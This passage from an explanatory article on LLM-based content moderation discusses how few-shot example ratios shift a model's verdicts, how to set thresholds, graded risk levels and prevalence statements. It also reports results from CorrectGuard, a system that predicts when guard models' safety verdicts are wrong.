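A team could set separate thresholds according to how many of a post's retrieved examples are harmful. Bonagiri and colleagues put the most relevant example last, so that example's label might matter too. With eight examples, grouping posts by the number of harmful examples and the last label gives 16 groups, and some would contain very few harmful posts. A logistic regression that predicts the correct label from the model's log-odds, the number of harmful examples and the last label needs less data. The number of harmful examples can also be real evidence about the post, so the regression would estimate how much of its effect on the model's output to keep.

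Forcing the same balance and label order for every post is simpler, but the offset could still vary with the content of the examples.

### When the model gives only a verdict

A team without label probabilities can still measure both error rates and use McNemar's test. It can also treat each prompt as one available setting and choose the one with the lowest weighted error. If a set with six harmful examples has a lower weighted error than one with four, the team can use it even though its ratio of harmful to benign examples does not reflect the prevalence of harmful content.

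A test that checks only the verdicts could miss a small shift that would matter for other posts. In *Represented but misread*, models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions, while their log-odds still varied.

A team can also ask the model for a graded answer. In its guide, Anthropic suggests four risk levels, from 0 for no risk to 3 for high risk, with automatic blocking for high-risk content and human review for users with many medium-risk messages. In the guide's example, a threat of violence is high risk and a conspiracy theory about 5G phones is medium risk. Four levels allow three possible thresholds, and the team can measure the errors at each.

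A team can also use the model's stated confidence to help choose which items people should review. Hu found that label probabilities were best at identifying likely errors, but stated confidence worked better than checking whether five repeated answers agreed. The benefit of review depends on the model. When Hu used label probabilities to set aside the least certain half of the items, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B but was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B.

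### Telling the model the true ratio

A team might try to cancel the effect of the examples with a sentence such as "Only 1% of posts on this forum are harmful." Hida and colleagues tested a similar sentence that gave the models the true share of relevant studies in each review, but their prompts contained no labelled examples. When the models judged one study at a time, the sentence changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's. It didn't reliably improve F2. When Llama judged 20 studies per prompt, the sentence changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

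Log-odds can respond much more strongly. *Represented but misread* found that when the stated share of AI-written texts changed, most post-trained models shifted their log-odds by more than Bayes' rule requires. The two results are compatible, because log-odds can move a long way without crossing the threshold. But they make it hard to predict whether a sentence about prevalence will have too little effect or too much.

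A team can tell the model to ignore the ratio of its examples instead of giving it the true ratio. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) uses a warning of this kind. Its system predicts whether a guard model's verdict was right, for services where privacy rules prevent people from reading users' messages. GPT-5.4 receives ten examples, each with a text, the guard model's verdict and whether that verdict was correct, and then judges a new verdict. In the basic version, about half of the examples show correct verdicts. The prompt includes a note that this ratio does not reflect the true error rate and an instruction to focus on the content.

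Faulkner and colleagues tested the system on 13 datasets, always taking the examples from the other 12. These are the averages for the basic version:

| Guard model | Guard model's accuracy | CorrectGuard's accuracy | Wrong verdicts caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 72% | 75% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 76.1% | 57% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 81.5% | 67% | 70% |

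CorrectGuard does better than always trusting the guard model, which would give the accuracy in the second column. But it still missed between 28% and 43% of the wrong verdicts.

The study doesn't show whether the warning helped. Faulkner and colleagues also tried two versions with automatically selected examples, one with automatically rewritten instructions as well, but both kept the warning. From the averages, GPT-5.4 seems to have labeled about 40%, 34% and 29% of the three guard models' verdicts incorrect, while the true shares were about 42%, 32% and 31%, so it doesn't seem to have reproduced the even split of its examples. The warning may have prevented this, or the ratio might not have affected GPT-5.4 anyway.

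A moderation team could test such a warning by running two sets of examples, one with two harmful examples and one with six, with and without the warning. If the warning works, the gap in error rates between the two sets should shrink.

CorrectGuard can't replace a labelled test set. Some versions use fine-tuned models to estimate the probability that a verdict is correct, but even the best-calibrated combination was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using these probabilities to decide which verdicts need a second check, rather than to estimate a guard model's overall accuracy.
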